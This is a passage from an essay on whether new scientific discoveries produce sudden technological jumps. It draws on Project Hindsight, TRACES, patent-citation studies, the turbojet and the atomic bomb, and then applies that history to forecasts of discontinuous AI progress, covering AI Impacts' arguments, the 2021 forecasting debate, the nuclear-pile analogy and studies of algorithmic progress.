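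Each year of delay takes only one year of progress off the jump, so what people do during the delay probably puts most jumps at greater risk. If they build weak versions first and improve them, the record rises in many small steps. The view that new science causes jumps is therefore most plausible if discoveries usually reach technology within a few years. Several large studies have looked at how long they take.

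### Weapons and the contraceptive pill

The US military departments spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and in the mid-1960s the Department of Defense tried to find out what its weapons had gained from it. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. The teams looked for knowledge that each system used and its predecessor had not. They asked the system's engineers where they had got it, then asked the people they named the same question, and continued until they reached whoever had the idea first.

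They called each step an event, meaning a new idea and the work that tested it. They documented 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many. They classified 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Nearly all the science was aimed at an already recognised problem. Two events, about 0.3 per cent of the total, were undirected science, which researchers do to extend knowledge.

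The early results were controversial because they seemed to suggest that the military got almost nothing from pure research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research in the United States, sponsored a study that reached nearly the opposite result. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a method of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them). The researchers charted the main events that led to each innovation and classed about 70 per cent of these events as "non-mission" research, done without a practical goal.

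| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| Sample | 20 military systems | five innovations |
| What the researchers traced | knowledge that the previous system had not used | main events leading to the innovation |
| How far back they went | about 1945 for technology, 1935 for some science | as far as the 1850s |
| Share of events from research without a practical goal | about 0.3% | about 70% |

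### Why the shares differ so much

Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each group looked. In TRACES, about 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones. A researcher who looked back only 20 years would therefore miss most of the pure science. The effect on the shares can be estimated for every hundred events:

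- all events: about 70 non-mission and 30 others
- non-mission events in the last 20 years: 70 × 30% = 21
- other events in the last 20 years: 30 × 62% ≈ 19
- non-mission share of the last 20 years: 21 / 40 ≈ 53%

(This treats all the other events as mission-oriented research. Some were development work, which tends to come later, so the true share would probably be somewhat lower than 53 per cent.)

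The shorter period therefore excludes about seven in ten of the pure-science events, but that alone only reduces their share from 70 per cent to around half, so it cannot explain a share of 0.3 per cent.

The Hindsight report itself contains signs of the older science it left out. Fewer than 16 per cent of the technological events drew on science done after 1935. The rest applied older theory, came from trial and measurement, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers relied on Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, usually through handbooks and tables, but Hindsight did not count this as an event because the previous generation of weapons had relied on them too.

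The choice of technologies also matters. Hindsight mostly compared a missile with an earlier missile or a mine with an earlier mine, and improving an existing device takes less new science than creating a new kind. TRACES started from new kinds of technology. Two of its five innovations, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools that scientists made for their own research, so one would expect them to depend heavily on science.

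The two groups may also have sorted similar work differently. A physicist might study semiconductors out of curiosity in a laboratory whose owner wants a better amplifier. The Hindsight teams judged motives partly from researchers' memories, often many years later, and a researcher whose work ended up in a missile may remember it as more purposeful than it was.

Critics also objected that Hindsight gave every event the same weight, so that the transistor counted no more than a better way to weld aluminium. Hindsight's defence was that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. This is a reasonable defence in a study of what a finished missile needs, but a weaker one in a study of what causes jumps, because the transistor offered a new way to amplify a signal, whereas a better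 weld improved an old way of joining metal.

However, Hindsight and TRACES report fairly similar delays. The Hindsight teams found that basic research aimed at a specific problem reached weapons about nine years after it was conceived, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. In TRACES, non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. People who disagree about how much technology owes to pure science can therefore still agree that pure science usually takes decades to reach technology.

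### Fifty advances at a time

Hindsight also suggests why a single discovery seldom makes a weapon much better than its predecessor. It took between five and seven events to make the 105-millimetre howitzer light enough for a helicopter to carry and increase its range by about 40 per cent. The second version of the Minuteman missile needed about 50 events for a roughly similar gain in effectiveness over the first. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary for the journal *Science*, gives as the most significant finding that better performance came largely from many innovations that reinforced each other. Only about 10 per cent of those innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system, 10 to 20 years before.

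If progress depends on 50 separate advances, even a brilliant one can make little difference to the total. The advances also tend to arrive at different times, which smooths the trend further. Engineers often looked for these advances only after committing to a design. About 60 per cent of the advances behind the Minuteman II missile came after its development had begun.

Among all 20 systems, the teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way to do something. One was the transistor and other solid-state devices. The other was the thermal battery, which can be stored in a missile for years because it stays inert until heat melts the material inside it. In general, scientists helped engineers most by explaining why a material or process behaved as it did.

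The report names the atomic bomb as one likely exception to the pattern of many small advances. It suggests that a study of the first fission bomb would probably find that a few very important events, involving Einstein, Enrico Fermi and a handful of other physicists, accounted for the new capability. This supports treating the bomb as a special case, because the report was not written to defend a theory of technological jumps. But the report did not trace the bomb's history as it traced the others, and doing so might have turned up many more events in the bomb's engineering.

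Hindsight cannot show how often discoveries are useful, because its teams started from knowledge that engineers had already used. For the same reason, the delays it measured leave out any discovery that was still unused in the 1960s.

### Citations between patents and papers

Databases that record which patents and papers cite each other later made a much larger sample possible. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. They measured each patent's distance from science by counting citations. A patent that cites a research article directly is one step away, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on. An article's distance is the number of steps to the nearest patent that builds on it.

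They found that 61 per cent of patents had a chain of citations leading back to a research article, and that 80 per cent of the articles that had been cited had a chain leading forward to a patent. Linked patents were typically two to four citations away from the nearest article, and linked articles were typically the same distance from the nearest patent.

These figures measure something different from Hindsight's 9 per cent, which was the share of advances that were science. Ahmadpoor and Jones counted how many patents had any science among their ancestors, and one article could be an ancestor of thousands of patents.

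A chain of citations from a patent to a research article is also easy to find. If every patent cites ten older ones, a patent leads back to as many as a thousand older patents in three steps, and only one of them needs to cite a research article. Inventors and patent examiners may cite work that the inventor never used. Even by this generous measure, 39 per cent of patents had no link to science.

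The distance of two to four steps is evidence against technology usually drawing on fresh discoveries. Most patents that depend on science seem to do so through earlier inventions, and each step takes time. If each took five years, an invention three steps from the science would come about 15 years after it.

Patents that directly cite papers, and papers directly cited by patents, had notably more impact in their own fields than others. Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer's findings are closer to what the science view predicts. Patents nearer to science are more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. They are also more novel, judging by their text, and more novel patents tend to be worth more.

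We would expect greater variation if science occasionally produced something far better than what came before, but greater variation isn't the same as a jump. A drug patent can be worth a fortune because it keeps competitors away, even if the drug isn't a century ahead of any trend. A patent can also be close to science without using a recent discovery, since it may cite an old article or one that only reports a careful measurement.

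### The delay in productivity

Economists have estimated the delay without tracing particular inventions. In *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth*, Adams (1990) measured the academic science accumulated over time and tested how well it explained productivity in manufacturing industries. Productivity is roughly how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour, capital and materials.

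Academic science took about 20 years to have an effect, and academic technology, which includes subjects such as engineering, took about ten. Science that reached an industry through other industries took about 30 years. Adams concludes that finding and maturing an idea takes far longer than the development periods found in studies of companies' research.

The twenty-year estimate is an average over whole industries, and it comes from a statistical relationship that other slow changes in the economy could affect. It also measures the delay until productivity rises, which comes after a discovery is first used, because a new process doesn't raise an industry's productivity much until many factories have adopted it. The first working device might appear five or ten years earlier, and the first device is usually the one that sets a record. Twenty years therefore probably overestimates the delay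 that matters for jumps.

### When science shows that a technology will fail

Science can also push engineers towards a radical change without revealing a new phenomenon. In *The origins of the turbojet revolution* (1980), the historian Edward Constant described one way this happens, which he called a presumptive anomaly. A technology still works well, but scientific theory implies that it will fail or work badly under conditions people expect to meet in future, or that a very different system would do much better. The anomaly is presumptive because nothing has gone wrong yet.

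His main example is the aircraft engine. In the late 1920s, piston engines and propellers were improving steadily, and nearly everybody in aviation was satisfied with them. But aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly close to the speed of sound, much faster than any aircraft of the time, and that a propeller could not drive it at that speed.

A propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft while it also turns, so its tip moves through the air faster than the aircraft does:

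tip speed = √(V² + (π × n × d)²)

V is the speed of the aircraft, n is the number of turns per second and d is the diameter of the propeller. A typical propeller on a Second World War fighter was 3.3 metres across and turned 1,400 times a minute. Its tips would move at about 277 metres per second when the aircraft flew at 300 miles per hour, about 301 at 400 miles per hour and about 329 at 500 miles per hour. The speed of sound at an altitude of 10,000 metres is about 300 metres per second. Near that speed, shock waves form on the blades, drag rises steeply and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power. A smaller or slower-turning propeller would delay the problem to a higher airspeed, but would make it harder to use a powerful engine.

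The power an aircraft needs grows with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. A piston engine that powerful would have been extremely heavy. A turbojet uses a turbine to drive a compressor and pushes the aircraft forward with its exhaust, so it needs no propeller. Theory suggested that engineers could make compressors and turbines much more efficient by designing their blades like small wings.

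The turbojet did not come from a new discovery in basic science, although Arthur counts it as radically new. Turbines had been driving generators and ships for decades, and the push from the exhaust follows from Newton's laws.

The argument for jet engines did not persuade most of the people who could have funded them. Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, proposed one in 1929. According to The Past's *Jet Man*, his superiors generally supported his ideas, but engine manufacturers ignored them and the Air Ministry rejected them almost out of hand. A German jet aircraft flew in August 1939, and both sides in the war had a few jet fighters in service in 1944, about 15 years after Whittle's proposal. Existing engine companies such as Rolls-Royce did much of the work of turning designs into reliable engines, using machines and methods they already had. Theory therefore helps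 explain why a few people started early, but it explains less about how the engine eventually succeeded.

*The Historical Evolution of Turbomachinery* describes radical innovations as those that allow "quantum leaps", and gives particular attention to the turbojet. But at first, jets barely put the airspeed record ahead of its trend. A German piston-engined aircraft set an official record of 469 miles per hour in April 1939, and a British jet raised it to 606 in November 1945. At the earlier rate of about 16 miles per hour a year, that gain of 137 would have taken 8.6 years. It took six and a half, so the record was only about two years ahead of trend. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in airspeed until 1956, seventeen years after the first jet flight.

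A presumptive anomaly may be less likely than a surprising discovery to cause a jump. The warning comes while the old technology can still improve, so some people can start on its replacement early, and the first versions may be only slightly better than the best old ones. One example isn't enough to establish this. If everyone had ignored the warning until propellers reached their limit, the speed record might have stopped rising for years, and the first good jet might then have looked more like a sudden jump.

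William Thomson's theory of long telegraph cables similarly predicted a problem, but engineers could solve it with a thicker copper core and keep the basic principle. A theory can therefore predict that a technology will fail without showing whether the solution is a radical change or a better version of the same technology.

### Was seven years unusually fast?

The first nuclear explosion came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission, which was exceptionally fast by the standards of Adams and TRACES. That delay is roughly a third of the 20 years that Adams found for academic science, and between a fifth and a third of the delay at which non-mission research was most frequent in TRACES.

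The bomb's timeline was less exceptional compared with the nine years that problem-directed research took in Project Hindsight. Hahn and Strassmann were not trying to make a weapon when they discovered fission, but within a few years almost all American work on fission had a military purpose. The research seems to have become directed unusually early, and then to have progressed at a fast but not extraordinary pace for directed research.

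The delay also depends on which discovery it is measured from. The atomic bomb came 42 years after Rutherford and Soddy's finding about the energy of radioactivity and 13 years after the discovery of the neutron. A chart like those in TRACES would include both, so most of the bomb's scientific history would look about as slow as that of other innovations. The bomb was unusual in how late the decisive discovery came. In TRACES, only about 15 per cent of non-mission events happened in the last ten years before the innovation.

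Major discoveries don't often lead to technology quickly, but the general timeline includes five cases where they did. This suggests that the bomb doesn't need a unique explanation.

Fission took longer to reach civilian use. In 1954, more than 15 years after fission was discovered, Obninsk in the Soviet Union became the first nuclear power station to supply a public electricity grid. Generating electricity is a different engineering problem from building a bomb, but both depend on the same reaction, and the builders of power stations could draw on what the weapons programmes had learned. Someone in 1939 who knew the physics and the usual delays, but did not expect a world war, could reasonably have predicted the first bomb for the late 1950s.

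## What the historical pattern can tell us about artificial intelligence

In 1937 the history of explosives gave no hint of the atomic bomb, because nuclear fission had not yet been discovered. Some people think AI could be in a similar position. If its builders are missing a basic insight about intelligence, whoever finds it might build a system far ahead of all earlier ones. The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do.

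### One missing algorithm

In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) describes her disappointment that years of argument about whether AI progress will be sudden had changed few minds, which led her to start collecting the reasons to expect a jump near AGI. The collection, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), covers eleven arguments, of which the one called "one algorithm" is closest to basic science.

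People may discover a simple technology in a few steps, or even one, and if it is also valuable, each step should bring a large gain. Intelligence might be simple. Evolution found it fairly quickly, and some people can imagine that much other intellectual work requires few mental moves beyond those needed to play Go. If nobody has found the algorithm for intelligence yet, its discovery could cause a jump. But deep learning, the training of large neural networks, may already be that algorithm. In that case, the remaining task is mostly to get enough hardware, which would more naturally produce steady progress.

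AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and jumps are rare, so a simple invention has a low chance of causing a jump even if simple inventions are unusually likely to cause them. It would have found the argument compelling if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is exceptionally simple and evidence that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps. AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments persuasive enough to put the chance of a large jump in AI above the "extremely low" base rate for all technologies, though it considered the question open.

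That base rate now looks higher than it did in 2018, when AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By April 2020 the collection had 63 events, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. AI Impacts last updated its page on AGI a month later and kept the words "extremely low".

The chance of a large robust discontinuity depends on whether we count by year or by data point. At a rate of 0.001 per trend per year, a trend has about a 1 per cent chance of having one in a decade. But if 1.4 per cent of new data points are such jumps, a metric that sets twenty records in a decade has about a 25 per cent chance of at least one. AI metrics set records often, so the two methods give very different forecasts for AI.

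### Base rates and the physics of bombs

In 2021 several researchers debated the use of such rates in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, both of MIRI, considered a sudden jump a serious possibility. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who also work on AI safety, expected more gradual progress.

Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics would one day allow a bomb that destroys a city. That person would learn almost nothing about how much more the bomb might destroy from the history of ships and buildings, and would learn more from even very uncertain reasoning about physics. Bensinger argued that the power of the first AGI similarly depends on how general intelligence works, not on how weak the first telescopes and steam engines were. Humans already show what general intelligence can do, since they learned biochemistry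 and particle physics with brains that evolved before either science existed. However, he did not expect AGI to be as extreme a case as nuclear weapons.

Shah partly agreed. If one past technology in twenty had made a comparable jump, he would give the bomb about a 5 per cent chance of making one, then raise that figure on learning that it used entirely new physics. He saw no detail about AI that justified a similar increase. He compared this reasoning to judging a random claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. It is reasonable to give the claim less than a 10 per cent chance at first, and much more after learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

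Christiano expected AI progress to become less jumpy as the field grew, because valuable technologies usually take a lot of work and greater rewards mean that more people are already looking for improvements. Yudkowsky answered that gradualist arguments sound plausible and then fail in practice. His example was Steve Jobs, who, in a story Yudkowsky had heard, could not find a successor nearly as good as himself, despite the billions of people in the world and the money Apple could offer. Christiano thought past progress in technology was a much closer comparison to AI. This seems right, because an industry does not refine a person's talent year after year as it refines batteries or computers.

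Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, objected to Bensinger's approach. He argued that if ignorance of the relevant facts justifies giving a jump a probability above 5 per cent, it also seems to justify giving such odds to many start-ups with a plausible story about transforming an industry. The investor Peter Thiel had backed several such companies working on physical technologies, and Karnofsky thought none had come close to its original vision.

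Nuño Sempere commented that his survey of fifty technologies gave a much higher rate of big jumps, 24 per cent. Shah found this a reasonable estimate of the chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history. But the debate was about a jump at the point when AI first reaches roughly human ability, and the chance of that should be lower.

Bensinger's argument shows that a low base rate is a poor guide once there is specific evidence of a new mechanism, but it does not provide that evidence for AI.

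### The bomb and the pile

These debates also include a second nuclear comparison, which is easy to confuse with the first. Yudkowsky has compared AI to a nuclear pile, a stack of fissile material. As people add material, little happens until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction grows much faster than anyone could add more. By analogy, an AI system might show little sign of improving itself until it reaches a critical level of ability, after which each improvement leads to more.

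A simple model shows why the change is so abrupt. Suppose each split nucleus causes k further splits on average. If k is below one, a single split leads to a limited total:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. A chain that starts with one split averages 10 splits in total when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1.01, the reaction can grow until something stops it. For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that each improvement allows the system to make.

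Grace pointed out that this is a different discontinuity from the jump in explosive power:

| | Explosives, 1940 to 1945 | One pile at critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | the best explosive anyone could make | the behaviour of a single pile |
| Cause | a move from chemical to nuclear energy | a little more of the same material |
| Supposed parallel in AI | a new insight into intelligence | a system that improves itself |

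Grace saw no obvious parallel in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The nuclear jump of 1945 is therefore not evidence that AI will improve itself explosively. A smooth record of past AI progress would not rule that out either, since a nuclear pile also shows little outward change until shortly before it goes critical.

AI Impacts considered self-improvement separately in 2018 and noted that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. People living through the whole process might still see it as one. Feedback loops are common, but few become strong enough to dominate everything around them, and AI Impacts wanted a quantitative model of this one before expecting it to be exceptional. The history of scientific discoveries cannot provide that model because it contains no information about k.

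### Image recognition and chess

The project measured two trends in AI. One was the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25 per cent of the images wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4 per cent wrong. This result helped persuade much of the field to adopt deep learning.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend in the raw error rate. That measure treats every percentage point as equal, although reducing the error rate from 50 to 49 per cent is probably easier than reducing it from 2 to 1 per cent. AlexNet was four years ahead on a logarithmic scale and six years ahead when measured by the reciprocal of the error rate. All three figures are very uncertain because they rest on only two earlier years of competition. AlexNet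 may have been more important for starting a period of faster progress than for the jump itself.

The chess record is much longer. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best program from 1984 to 2018 and finds no discontinuity equal to ten years of progress. The largest departure it notes from the trend, in 2008, equaled four years. (The 2018 page on AGI dates it to 2007 and puts it at slightly over five years.) Grace found the trend so smooth that she noticed even this small step. She also noted that two AI trends are a small sample, and that people persistently believe AI quickly gets good at a task once it can do it at all.

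### How large a jump would have to be

More recent figures cover a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI systems into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reports that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before.

This is a change in growth rate, which would not count as a jump under the project's method. The formula is D = (k − 1) × g, where k is now the ratio of the new rate to the old one. Progress 1.9 times as fast would produce a ten-year discontinuity only if about eleven years passed between one record and the next, but AI developers set new records several times a year.

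A sudden advance in the index would also have to be enormous to count:

- ten-year discontinuity at 15 points a year: 10 × 15 = 150 points at once
- actual rise from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026): 167 − 125.8 ≈ 41 points
- the same rise if it had happened overnight: 41 / 15 ≈ 2.7 years of progress

If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the day after GPT-4, the project would not have called it a discontinuity. Even at the slower rate before April 2024, about 8 points a year, the gap between the two models would equal only five years of progress.

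The ten-year bar is a poor test of whether a jump in AI would matter, because a year brings far more change in a fast field than in a slow one. A jump of two years, or 30 points, would cover nearly three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts was interested in jumps partly because one might give a single group a decisive advantage. Even if rivals caught up quickly, a lot could happen first. There is therefore good reason to worry about a two-year jump in AI, even if ten-year jumps are very unlikely.

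### A few large innovations or many small ones

The missing-insight argument is more plausible if past progress came from a few big ideas. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms made training about 20,000 times as efficient in nine years. It attributes about a fifth of this gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, the network design behind most language models since 2017. That share is equivalent to nearly two years of progress in the field.

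Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations by removing or replacing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much more computing power the model then needed to perform equally well. Most components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, with the gain from the transformer itself, predicted a combined factor of 21.7, but the actual factor was 7.9.

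They then trained models of different sizes and compared transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. At a modest level of performance the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending these lines to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

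| Innovation | Saving in computing power | Share of the gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less steady than smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

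The extrapolation is very long, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), whereas many language models of 2023 had billions. The two main innovations still account for most of the gain even if the difference in how the networks scale is 25 per cent larger or smaller than measured. But the experiments leave out improvements in data and everything after 2023, including newer methods of reinforcement learning. Estimates of the transformer's contribution also vary. Gundlach and colleagues quote a 60-fold saving from Ho's study, whereas the fifth comes from a version that uses a factor of seven.

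The transformer was a large innovation, but it did not necessarily cause a large jump, because its advantage grew with the computing power used for training. That advantage is estimated at about 77 times at the computing power typical of notable models in 2017. Developers gained the rest of the advantage gradually, as they paid for larger training runs.

Whether even a 77-fold gain would count as a jump depends on how fast efficiency was improving before it. Ho and colleagues' figures imply that efficiency multiplied by 2.83 each year, and at that rate a 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress. A ten-year discontinuity would require a single innovation to improve efficiency by a factor of about 33,000. But the 2.83 average includes the transformer's own contribution. If the small innovations alone set the pace, with their combined factor of 2.6 spread evenly over eleven years, efficiency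 grew about 9 per cent a year and the transformer was equal to about 50 years of progress. This second estimate is crude, since it leaves out gains from better data and may miss other early improvements, but it shows that a smooth average can hide a jump that contributed much of it.

### Is there anything in nature left to discover?

The two large innovations were a design, the transformer, and a better rule for dividing training compute between model size and data. Neither was a discovery about nature, and like the *Great Eastern*, neither required a revision of physics. If AI continues to improve through designs, data and computing power, the bomb and the copper oxides may be the wrong precedents for it.

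People disagree about whether a new basic insight will cause a sudden jump in AI. Nate Soares of MIRI described two possibilities in his summary of the 2021 debate. In one, researchers already have nearly all the basic insights they need, AlexNet was the equivalent of the Wright brothers' first aircraft, and the rest is a long process of scaling up. In the other, large insights are still missing, and progress will be fast once somebody finds them.

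A commenter on the discussion compared the human brain to the Sun as physicists saw it around 1870. Chemical burning and gravitational collapse could not have kept the Sun shining for as long as the geological record required, a strong sign that it had an unknown source of energy. The brain proves that general intelligence is possible, but nobody has comparable proof that larger versions of present AI systems could not match it.

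Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, a possibility that fits neither world neatly. Researchers who rely on small experiments would probably discard it, and its unused advantage would grow as computing power increased, much as the potential gain from copper oxides grew while chemists studied them only as catalysts. The first group to try it at full scale might then see a sudden improvement. But Bednorz could make his samples in a day, whereas few organisations can afford to train a very large model just to find out whether an algorithm that did poorly in small experiments does better at scale.
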